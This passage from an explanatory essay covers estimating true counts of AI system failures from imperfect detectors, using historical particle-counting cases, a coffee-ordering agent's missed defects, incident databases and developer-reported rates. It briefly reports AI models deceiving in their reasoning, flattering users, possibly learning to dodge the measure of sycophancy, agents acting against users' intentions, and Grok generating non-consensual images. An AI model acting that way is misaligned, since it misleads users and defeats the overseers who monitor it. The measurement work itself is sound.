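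These are errors on the long-run monthly average. If the detector catches each failure independently, clustering doesn't change the error on last month's number of failures, which is still about 28 if the efficiency is known exactly. But a detector may record either all the failures from one cause or none of them. If it had a 20 percent chance of recording each cluster, the error on last month's number would be about 63 for the eight clusters and 148 for the last row of the table.

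Examining more conversations from the same month hardly reduces the error on the monthly average. With eight clusters, the other million conversations would mostly contain more failures from the same eight causes. The uncertainty comes from variation in the number of causes from month to month, so the company needs more months of data.

An estimate of 200 ± 166 isn't much use, and the bell curve behind it is a poor approximation when one cause dominates. Bohm and Zech suggest resampling instead. For the AI system, this means giving each cause a random number of copies, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, adding up the failures, and repeating this thousands of times. The large cause would be absent from about 37 percent of the simulated months, and the estimate in those months would average 35.

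A company in this position should deal with the large cause separately. If the cause was a faulty template, the company can search its logs for every conversation that used the template and count those failures directly. The seven single failures then give an estimate of 35 ± 13 failures from all other causes, before allowing for uncertainty in the efficiency.

### Counting causes

The simplest remedy for clustering is Marsden and Barratt's correction for actinium, which counts each pair as one event. Abraham and colleagues similarly grouped 565 media reports about self-driving cars into 75 incidents. Of the 128 months they covered, 57 percent had no incident, close to the 56 percent that a Poisson distribution with the same average would give. Treating the reports as independent would give a relative error of about 4 percent, but 75 incidents justify at best about 12 percent.

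People can often agree on causes if the categories are broad. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), reviewers sorted 156 severe incidents into four types of cause, and their agreement scored about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Deciding whether two wrong answers came from the same flaw in a model is harder. Grouping unrelated failures together makes the estimate's margin of error too large, and splitting up a real cluster makes it too small.

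A count of causes also can't replace a count of failures. An engineer may want to know there are eight bugs to fix, but the company still needs the estimate of 200 to know how many conversations went wrong.

### Which causes stay hidden

If detections are independent, a cause that produced s failures has several chances to be noticed:

chance of noticing the cause = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ

At p = 0.2, the chance of noticing a cause is 20 percent if it produced one failure and 67 percent if it produced five. The number of failures, s, includes those that nobody recorded. Each cause with five recorded failures in the earlier table probably produced about 25 in total, which made it almost certain to be noticed.

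Suppose the 200 failures came from 100 causes that struck once and 20 that struck five times:

| Failures per cause | Causes | Noticed, on average | Never noticed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Five | 20 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

Unseen causes are therefore mostly those that have rarely caused failures. They may matter more later, for example if a new product uses the same template.

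The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works for causes too, with each one weighted by its chance of being noticed:

estimated causes = Σ 1 / [1 − (1 − p)ˢ]

A lone failure counts as 5, and a cause that produced five failures counts as about 1.5. On average this gives the correct total of 120. Dividing the 33 or so causes noticed by 0.2 would give about 167.

Finding s is difficult. Once evaluators recognise a cause, they may be able to search the logs for its other failures. The number of its failures already recorded is a poor substitute, because about eight of the 20 larger causes would have exactly one recorded failure and look like lone failures. Using the recorded number as s would give an average estimate of about 155.

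Repeated failures also help less if the detector always misses certain causes. Suppose it still examines half the conversations, but in those it catches every failure from 40 percent of causes and none from the rest. A cause that produces five failures then has only a 39 percent chance of being noticed.

### A failure rate that follows no law

A radioactive source also changes over time, but in a known way, so Geiger and Marsden could correct their counts for its decay. In the thickness experiments, they checked the corrections by counting with the same foils at different times. After about 80 minutes the corrections became unreliable because traces of radon had mixed with the radium C.

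An AI system's failure rate has no decay law, and it can jump whenever the company changes something. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
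- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

Splitting the count by release helps if the company knows when each change took effect. Suppose the month in the running example had 30 days with equal traffic, and a new version came out after day 20. People confirmed 10 failures from before the release and 30 from after. If the detector caught the same share of failures in both versions, the estimates are 50 failures before the release and 150 after it. The total is still 200, but the rate rose from 37.5 to 225 failures per million conversations. If nothing else changes,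 the company should expect about 450 failures next month rather than 200.

Each period has fewer failures to count, so its rate is less certain. If failures are independent and the efficiency is known, the 30 later failures give an error of about 82 on the forecast of 450. A company that released a new version every week might have only ten confirmed failures per version, which gives each rate an error of 32 percent. Changes other than new models also have to count as releases. The April instruction was two sentences in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In August 2025, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

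### Clustered errors in AI evaluations

Test questions often come in clusters too. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests repeat each question in several languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a cluster-adjusted standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a failure scores 1 and everything else scores 0, s̄ is almost zero when failures are rare. Multiplying the formula by n² then gives approximately the sum of squared cluster sizes used above.

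Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The errors are in points on a 100-point scale. Because DROP's 9,622 questions are clustered, they give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Clustering has little effect on RACE-H, so evaluators have to measure its effect on each test.

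Repeated runs of the same question form another kind of cluster. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 percent of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem, ρ, had a median of 0.744. With R runs per problem, treating all runs as independent makes the error too small by a factor of

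√[1 + (R − 1)ρ] = √(1 + 4 × 0.744) ≈ 2

if the aim is to predict performance on new problems. With intervals that allowed for this, Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the intervals by at most 23 percent for any model and 14 percent for the median model, so evaluators would usually gain more from adding problems. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers vary relatively little. At a higher setting, the runs would probably agree less often.

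Many evaluations of AI agents still report a single run with no error bars, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates clustered errors from the output of common evaluation programs using only statistical routines that are decades old. The evaluator still has to specify which results belong together.

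## What happens when the detector's errors are not random?

The corrections so far assume that a detector catches a fixed share of failures and raises false alarms at a fixed rate, but real detectors are often less regular. A classifier may catch most failures of one kind and none of another, and people may see more when they expect to see more. In the 1920s, two laboratories that counted flashes on zinc sulphide screens argued for about four years over results that seem to have depended on what the people counting knew about the experiment.

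### Protons from carbon

After moving to Cambridge in 1919, Rutherford bombarded light elements with alpha particles and counted the protons that came out of their nuclei, with James Chadwick becoming his main collaborator. Protons were scarce, and their flashes were fainter than those of alpha particles. At the Institute for Radium Research in Vienna, Hans Pettersson and Gerhard Kirsch did similar experiments and reported protons from elements that yielded none in Cambridge. In *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch α-Partikeln* (1927), Kirsch and Pettersson acknowledged that the two sets of results contradicted each other considerably.

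Carbon became the test case. In the next part of the same series, Pettersson (1927) explained that carbon was of special interest because its atom weighs exactly three times as much as a helium atom. Physicists could therefore picture the carbon nucleus as three helium nuclei, and a proton coming out of it would be hard to explain.

Chadwick checked the Cambridge observers with Geiger and Werner's double count and declared them trustworthy. But according to a laboratory notebook entry quoted in *The Radioactivists* (Hughes, 1993), a history of nuclear research in this period, the test worked best at 10 to 15 flashes a minute. That was less than half the rate the observers faced in real experiments. A double count also can't identify imaginary flashes, because a flash that one observer imagines looks the same on the tapes as a real one that the other missed.

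Chadwick went to Vienna in December 1927. In *Interview of James Chadwick by Charles Weiner* (Weiner, 1969), he recalled that the people counting flashes there always knew what was happening in the experiment. On 12 December, while Pettersson was mostly absent, Chadwick took over. He left the apparatus unchanged but ran the two women who were counting "up and down the scale like a cat on a piano", as he told Rutherford, choosing the order of the settings himself and keeping it from them.

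Most of the settings differed in the thickness of absorbing material in front of the screen. The thinnest absorber let through scattered alpha particles as well as any protons. Thicker ones stopped the alpha particles, so any extra flashes should have come from protons. Chadwick also took counts with the alpha particles cut off, so that nothing could knock protons out of the carbon.

| Setting | Flashes in each 20 seconds | Average |
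|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mm absorber | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| 8.3 mm absorber | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 14.7 mm absorber | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| 36.3 mm absorber | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| 76.6 mm absorber | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alpha particles cut off | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

At the three middle thicknesses, where the Vienna group expected protons, the counters saw 25 flashes in 15 intervals, or about 1.7 per interval. They saw more, 2.25 per interval, with the alpha particles cut off. Subtracting this background leaves −0.6 ± 0.6 protons per interval, so there is no sign of protons from carbon.

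The numbers are small, though, so they still allow for up to about half a proton flash per interval. Chadwick told Rutherford that the results made it doubtful that much came from carbon, but did not prove that nothing did. The background doesn't look steady either. If it had been the same with the thickest absorber as with the alpha particles cut off, the chance of all 18 flashes falling in the cut-off intervals would be about 1 in 300. The counters may still have been guessing at the setting, or something else may have changed during the evening.

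Chadwick ran a second trial the next day, with the same result.

### Was it a fair test?

Hughes sees Chadwick's visit to Vienna as one laboratory imposing its protocol on another. The Vienna group got consistent results with its own counting method, but Chadwick showed that it could not reproduce them with his. The treatment was unequal, because when Pettersson visited Cambridge in May 1927, his hosts showed him the apparatus and talked with him, but he ran no such test on their counters.

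Hiding the settings from the person counting flashes guards against a real source of error. If the count depends on whether that person knows protons should be arriving, then some of the flashes they count don't come from protons.

A more serious worry is that the test made the counters worse at seeing protons. One participant remembered Chadwick as cold and unfriendly, and said that nobody spoke during the trials. Chadwick recalled the Vienna group suggesting that the counters' eyes were tired so late in the day. The counters still saw about ten flashes per interval when alpha particles could reach the screen, but proton flashes were fainter, so they would have missed those first.

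Chadwick could have checked this by secretly including a setting known to produce protons. Alpha particles knock protons out of paraffin wax, which contains hydrogen, and he had already used wax to test his own counters in Cambridge. Hughes doesn't mention Chadwick using such a control in Vienna.

Some later historians blamed the counters and described them as technicians. Rentetzi (2003), in *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Vienna, 1910-1938*, objected that the women in Pettersson's group had studied physics and designed their own experiments. Elisabeth Kara-Michailova, the one counter whose name Chadwick half remembered, had built instruments for comparing the brightness of flashes. Rentetzi (2004), in *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Interwar Vienna*, found that women made up more than a third of the institute's personnel between 1919 and 1934. Chadwick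 was sure that the counters had been honest but thought they had deluded themselves, which would mean that their training had not protected them from self-deception.

Stefan Meyer, the institute's director, offered to retract the results publicly. Chadwick thought it kinder to say nothing, and both sides dropped the matter. So physicists elsewhere still thought the question was open, and a group in Berlin kept working on it.

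The affair also raised doubts about older results. In 1928 Julius Chariton, a Cambridge student who investigated the counting of flashes, pointed out that the evidence for the nucleus depended almost entirely on such counts. But an error of one or two flashes per interval ruins a result only when the signal itself is that small. Such an error could hardly have produced the nearly five-thousandfold rise in counts that Geiger and Marsden found from large to small angles.

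### Peaks that moved with the counter's beliefs

At Columbia University, Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes reported that alpha particles captured electrons only at sharply defined voltages. Barnes counted flashes by eye, and the count rose at each of these voltages. Irving Langmuir, a researcher at General Electric, came to watch on 23 April 1930.

When Barnes knew the voltages, he averaged about 54 flashes with no voltage and 103 at a supposed peak. Langmuir then gave a written schedule to Harvard Hull, the student who set the voltages, and kept it from Barnes. This time Barnes averaged about 63 at the peak voltage, leaving out one count he said was out of focus, and about 70 at 320 volts, where there should have been no peak.

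Barnes could easily have guessed the settings by watching Hull, who sat about four feet away. Hull had to keep adjusting the voltage when it was on but could lean back when it was off. Langmuir therefore used 320 volts instead of zero. When Hull leaned back anyway, Langmuir whispered to him to pretend to adjust the voltage.

Barnes had based his results on more than 700,000 flashes. If chance were the only source of error, a count that large would be accurate to about 0.1 percent, but counting more flashes does not reduce an error caused by the observer's expectations. Davis and Barnes repeated the work with electrical counters, failed to confirm it, and withdrew their claims in 1931. Langmuir opened his 1953 lecture, *Pathological Science*, with the case.

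### A judge whose notes nobody used

A detector of AI failures can also make errors that follow a pattern. The ordering agent mentioned earlier takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. Zhang and colleagues at Lumivate, the company behind it, compared the agent's automated checks with a human review of the same conversations.

A program simulated the customers, who sent five to nine messages each. A language-model judge scored each conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether the conversation passed.

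An analyst read the full transcripts and the agent's calls to its ordering software to establish what had actually gone wrong. The analyst recorded a pattern only if the same behaviour recurred across several conversations, types of customer request or languages, so one-off failures didn't count. In the largest batch, each finding also went through a second review designed to refute it, which confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems and rejected 22.

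In one batch, the automated checks had caught two of the nine failure patterns the analyst found, or 22 percent, with a 95 percent range from 6 to 55 percent. In the batch of 100 conversations, the gate had caught none of the 23 confirmed defects, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 14 percent. The numbering of the conversations suggests that the batch of 100 includes all of the first batch. If so, the two catches can't have come from the gate, although the study attributes them to it, because the gate passed all 100 conversations. They probably came from the system's log of low scores.

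The worst misses were failures that span several messages. Suppose a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. If the agent has lost track of which order that was, its last reply can still be polite and fluent, and a judge that mainly scores the last reply will not flag the error.

Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's detection as medium for replies in the wrong language, low for imaginary items in the cart and close to none for lost references like this one. These ratings summarise examples and are not measured rates. But the judge's score sheet had no category for 15 of the 30 patterns found across all the batches, which concerned things such as the contents of the cart, safety or recovery from an interruption.

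In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. A keyword search classed 114 of these notes as about the cart or order confirmation, and the judge had marked 113 of those conversations down for brand voice, the loosest category. None of the 125 failed the gate, because the gate did not use the notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule for a particular message.

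The gate's detection efficiency for these defects was therefore close to zero. The judge's may have been much higher, but nobody has measured it, and many of the judge's notes may be false alarms. The judge wrote a note in 57 percent of conversations. When two people independently read 80 conversations without the judge's output, one found defects in 15 (19 percent) and the other in nine (11 percent). Unless the samples were very different, either many of the notes were wrong or both readers missed many defects.

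One reader flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 flagged by both. A double count gives an estimate of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations with defects, only one more than the 16 they found between them. But they read the same transcripts with the same instructions, so they may well have overlooked the same defects.

The study doesn't give an efficiency that can be used elsewhere. The numbers are small, and they count different things, patterns in "2 of 9" and individual defects in "0 of 23". One analyst decided what the 23 defects were. A company was studying its own product, and it used simulated customers. Their requests were deliberately weighted toward the long, complicated orders on which the gate is weakest, so the gate would probably do somewhat better with real customers. The explanation for the misses is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues could check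 in the software that the gate did not use the judge's output.

### A kind of failure the count says nothing about

A *blind spot* is a kind of failure that a detector catches rarely or never. The running example, with 40 confirmed failures and half of the conversations examined, shows how much damage one can do. Suppose there were A failures of a kind that the detector catches 80 percent of the time, and B of a kind that it never catches. The expected number of confirmed failures is

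0.5 × (0.8 × A + 0 × B) = 0.4 A

Setting this equal to 40 gives A = 100. Under the Poisson model, the probability of recording exactly 40 is

(0.4 A)⁴⁰ e^(−0.4 A) / 40!

B has dropped out of the formula. The 40 failures are exactly as probable if B is zero as if it is ten thousand, so no statistical method can estimate B from them:

| Failures of the kind it catches | Failures of the kind it never catches | Total | True average efficiency | Expected confirmed failures |
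|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 0.008 | 40 |

Dividing by an average efficiency doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which failures the evaluators planted. Suppose the detector's 20 catches out of 50 planted failures were 20 of the 25 of the first kind and none of the 25 of the second. The estimate would then be 200 no matter which row of the table was true. If the evaluators had instead planted 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second, the detector would have caught about 32, and the same 40 confirmed failures would have given an estimate of 125.

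Examining more conversations would make the estimate of A more precise, but B would remain unknown. The Rogan-Gladen formula has the same weakness, because it also uses a single average efficiency.

An efficiency slightly above zero helps only in principle, because the upper limit on B grows without bound as the efficiency approaches zero. Catching none of 25 planted failures is compatible with any efficiency from zero to about 11 percent, so evaluators learn from that test that they have a blind spot, but they can't use it to set an upper limit on B.

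Estimating B requires a method that can reveal that kind of failure. If readers would recognise such a failure, reading a random sample of conversations puts a limit on B, which the detector's count cannot do. The limit is loose unless the sample is very large. For the ordering agent, recognising the failure meant reading the whole conversation and seeing what the agent had done to the cart.

### Hiding the answer, switching off the source

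*Blinding* means hiding anything that could tell the people counting what to expect. It takes little effort, and it would have exposed the errors in Vienna and at Columbia much sooner. In AI evaluation, the people most at risk of being swayed by their expectations are those who confirm a detector's flags. If they know that every conversation they review was flagged, they may see failures that aren't there. To prevent this, a team can mix in unflagged conversations, remove the detector's comments and hide which version of the system wrote the replies. Zhang and colleagues did much of this for their 80 conversations by removing the judge's scores, its notes and the gate's verdict.

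Blinded reviewers may still guess what has been hidden from them, as Barnes could have done from Hull's posture. For instance, two versions of an AI system may have recognisable styles. A simple check is to ask reviewers to guess which version they are reading. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

Blinding does not help a detector catch a kind of failure it has no way to detect. A judge that reads only the last reply will miss a mistake in the cart whether or not it is told which version it is scoring.

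Counting with the source off reveals false alarms. Chadwick counted an average of 2.25 flashes with the alpha particles cut off. Without that figure, the 1.5 to 1.8 flashes behind the thicker absorbers would have looked like protons. For AI systems, the equivalent is to hide conversations known to be clean among the flagged ones that people are checking. If reviewers "confirm" failures in 2 percent of the clean conversations, they would probably also confirm about 20 of the thousand false alarms in the running example, compared with 40 real failures.

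A source-off control can't show what a detector misses, so finding those misses requires a control with the source on, such as Chadwick's paraffin wax or a planted failure, hidden in the same way as the source-off control. This second control matters most when a test finds nothing. In Cambridge, H. C. Webster looked for the Columbia peaks with an electrical counter, which expectations couldn't bias, and saw none. He still couldn't be certain whether the peaks didn't exist or the counter had failed to register them.

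Evaluators can also plant failures of each kind and estimate the efficiency for each separately:

estimated total = Σ nₖ / (coverage × dₖ)

where nₖ is the number of confirmed failures of kind k and dₖ is the detector's efficiency for that kind. Suppose 35 of the 40 confirmed failures were confined to a single message, where the detector catches 80 percent, and five spanned several messages, where it catches 10 percent. The estimates are 35 / (0.5 × 0.8), or about 88, and 5 / (0.5 × 0.1), or 100. More than half of the estimated failures come from just five confirmed ones. Chance alone gives the 100 an error of about 45, even if the 10 percent is exact.

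This is much better than a single average, because the result no longer depends on how many failures of each kind the evaluators planted. They still have to know the kinds and sort planted and real failures in the same way. They also have to leave any kind with an efficiency of zero out of the sum, because they can't divide by zero, and they can't plant kinds of failure that they haven't thought of.

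Improving the detector may be easier than correcting for its errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories to the judge's score sheet, letting a low score fail a conversation at the gate, and showing the judge how the cart changed between messages. They expect new categories alone to improve the labels more than the share of failures caught, but they have not tested this. The gate would also need a threshold. If it had failed every conversation with a note about a suspected bug, 125 of the 220 would have failed, and the company would have had to find out how many were false alarms.

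## What do published counts of AI failures leave out?

Zhang and colleagues could check the ordering agent's release gate against a full reading of the same conversations, but readers of a published count of AI failures usually have no such check. To estimate the true number of failures, they need the denominator, the coverage and the detection efficiency, and hardly any published count includes all three.

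### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public list of harms that people attribute to AI. Anyone can submit a case, usually from a news story, and editors decide what to include. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. If the incidents were independent, that rise would be more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It still doesn't mean that AI became more dangerous, because the count is a product of three numbers:

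incidents recorded = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

AI use certainly grew. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Assuming the database kept recording the same share of incidents, incidents per use would have fallen by about 73 percent if all AI use had grown that fast, but risen by about a quarter if use had grown by only a quarter. The share recorded may also have changed, for instance because journalists wrote more about AI.

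The database's editors also keep revising the figures for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The 2026 AI Index gives the same count for 2024, 233 incidents, as Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), so it probably leaves out any 2024 incidents that the editors have added since then.

The OECD runs a separate monitor that searches the web for news reports of AI incidents. Its count reached 435 a month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The AI Incident Database averaged 30 a month in 2025. A gap that large must come mostly from how the two projects define and collect incidents. Matching their lists would allow a double count, but both rely heavily on the press, so the estimate would miss most incidents that no journalist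 wrote about.

Other industries have measured how much their reporting systems miss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation regulator. The equivalent share is unknown for AI incidents in general and for narrower lists such as METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which describes 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

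### Rates need a denominator

If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nobody can tell which without a denominator. He considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

Published counts of AI failures usually leave out how often the AI was used. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but they don't have to disclose which decisions AI influenced.

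In a hospital, the difficulty is choosing a denominator. Suppose an AI system was active in 1,000 patient visits and produced 300,000 outputs, and clinicians responded to 5,000 of them. If ten patients came to harm, the rate is 1 in 100 visits, 1 in 500 clinical decisions or 1 in 30,000 outputs. Two hospitals' rates can be compared only if both use the same denominator. Santoro adds that none of these rates would show that the AI caused the harm, because that would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

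A denominator also doesn't correct for missed failures. If staff at one hospital report twice the share of harms that staff at another do, its harm rate will look twice as high even when patients at both are equally safe.

### A test on self-driving cars

Health agencies have long worked with incomplete counts. During an epidemic they may not know how many people are ill, but they can often judge whether an outbreak is growing or has settled down. Abraham and colleagues, whose project Santoro advises, apply the same idea to AI incidents in a paper from April 2026. They sort each type of incident into one of six phases:

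- *No evidenced occurrence:* nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody looked.
- *Rare occurrence:* incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
- *Rapid expansion and unmitigated:* incidents increase faster than use does, and there are no effective controls.
- *Endemic and unmitigated:* the rate settles at a high level.
- *Endemic and mitigated:* incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
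- *Rare and mitigated:* controls keep incidents infrequent and minor.

The method adjusts the count for reporting delays, divides it by a measure of use, and tries to remove the effect of media attention. Fixed rules then assign a phase based on the result's level and recent trend.

California offers an unusually good check on published counts because companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the period as 85 months, although those dates span 74.) In any one month, the database had at most four incidents, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

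The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays. When Abraham and colleagues applied the phase rules to each series, the phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 months, which put those months in the first phase, and the state's series was never in that phase. In the remaining months, knowing the database's phase was still almost no help in identifying the state's.

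The share of collisions that the database included seems to have varied so much that even its trend is unreliable. A small but steady share would still have given a useful trend. The comparison with the state's compulsory reports is a little unfair, because those reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. They also include crashes that another driver caused, so even compulsory reports are a count of collisions rather than AI failures.

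From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in testing explains the number of incidents better than worsening safety does. But if the rate per mile had been constant, a trend at least this strong would have appeared by chance about 27 percent of the time, so the data don't establish that driving became safer.

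Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts assign the phases, using the incident data and their knowledge of the industry. To demonstrate this, the researchers read the database's reports and picked out three turning points, including the company Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in 2023. Two of the three matched important changes in the state's record. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had analysed the state's record themselves and no independent panel repeated the exercise.

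Deepfakes have no equivalent of vehicle mileage, so the estimate of their use relies on the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub. That number measures interest in the tools but not how many fakes people made.

### Incidents that reporting rules miss

Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined which incidents such rules would catch. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance, and applied them to ten documented incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two qualified for an alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

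Existing laws would leave more failures unreported. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) becomes a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but is unlikely to learn what the thieves do next. The law also has very high thresholds, such as serious injury to more than 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. A breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

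Rules that assess each incident separately also miss harm that builds up across incidents. At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, too low to trigger a response, although the total harm was severe. Financial firms in the European Union must combine computer incidents that share a cause. Grouping AI failures by cause gives a more realistic margin of error, and it would also help regulators notice them.

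Some harms have no clear beginning or end, such as the gradual effect of a chatbot on a user's mental health. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators respond when the rate rises above an agreed level. Companies would first have to measure that rate continuously.

Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents that were already public, so their exercise can't show what share of all incidents the rules would miss. Their results also depend on judgement. Neither the Grok case nor the one about psychological harm reached the required severity of 4 in any single category, but they escalated both because of the combined harm.

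### Failures that nobody complained about

Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. The users had free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. After removing adversarial and sexually explicit conversations and immediate refusals, Potts and Sudhof drew a random sample of 100,000 in English and had Claude Opus 4.6 classify them.

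Opus found failures in 62,557. In 79 percent of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12 percent the user did, and Opus labelled the other 9 percent as mixed. A detector that relied on users' reactions would therefore have an efficiency of 12 percent, or 21 percent if it also caught every mixed case.

The denominator and coverage are known here, but Opus's efficiency is not. Three language models first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a user expressing frustration. Opus then classified the conversation from a summary of the tags, without seeing the conversation itself. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus about 94 percent of the time when both used the summaries, but only 86 percent when both read the conversations directly. A mistake in a summary would mislead both models, so higher agreement doesn't mean higher accuracy. Potts and Sudhof read conversations themselves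 to develop the categories, but their agreement figures compare models only with each other.

Many of the 62,557 counted failures may also be false alarms. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops replying, but satisfied users do that too. If half of the invisible failures weren't failures at all, the overall failure rate would fall from 63 to 38 percent. Invisible failures would still make up 65 percent of the rest, so false alarms affect the finding that most failures draw no complaint less than they affect the failure rate.

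In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 percent.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages again. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the original users never saw the new answers, so they couldn't have complained about them. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although one of the four models, Opus 4.6, graded its own answers.

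### Rates from live use

Developers can examine their own traffic, which gives them the best chance of measuring all three quantities. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares how often OpenAI's models were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In a random sample of live responses, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI didn't give the rates themselves, the sample size or the share of cases its detector missed.

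The comparison is still useful if the detector caught the same share of sycophantic responses from both models. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to score well on a measure of sycophancy. If a similar method was used to check the live responses, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid mainly the kinds of flattery that the method detects, and the true improvement would be smaller than the measured one.

OpenAI also measured deception by using a monitor to read the reasoning its models write before they answer. According to AEI, an American think tank, the company found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8 percent of responses from its o3 model and 2.1 percent from GPT-5-thinking. Published rates rarely come with a measured detection efficiency, but this monitor was found to catch 84 percent of deceptive cases, and 81 percent of its flags were correct.

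If these are the shares that the monitor flagged, o3's corrected rate is 4.8 × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 4.6 percent. The misses and false alarms nearly cancel. The same calculation gives 2.0 percent for GPT-5-thinking, but it assumes that 81 percent of the flags were correct for both models. If OpenAI measured the 81 percent on o3, and the monitor wrongly flagged honest responses equally often for both models, GPT-5-thinking's rate would be about 1.4 percent, because a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

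For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates that 99.9534 percent of outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy. This forecast, based on the mix of conversations people had with an earlier model, implies about 466 violations per million outputs. Even with a perfect detector, reducing the standard error to one unit in the last decimal place would take a random sample of roughly 470 million outputs. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 2,000 would produce about the same rate even if there were no violations.

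Gomez and colleagues quote two more figures from developers. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as undermining a user's own judgement, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Both figures have a denominator, but they count warning signs rather than failures. The AI system may have responded well to a user in distress.

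### Rates from designed tests

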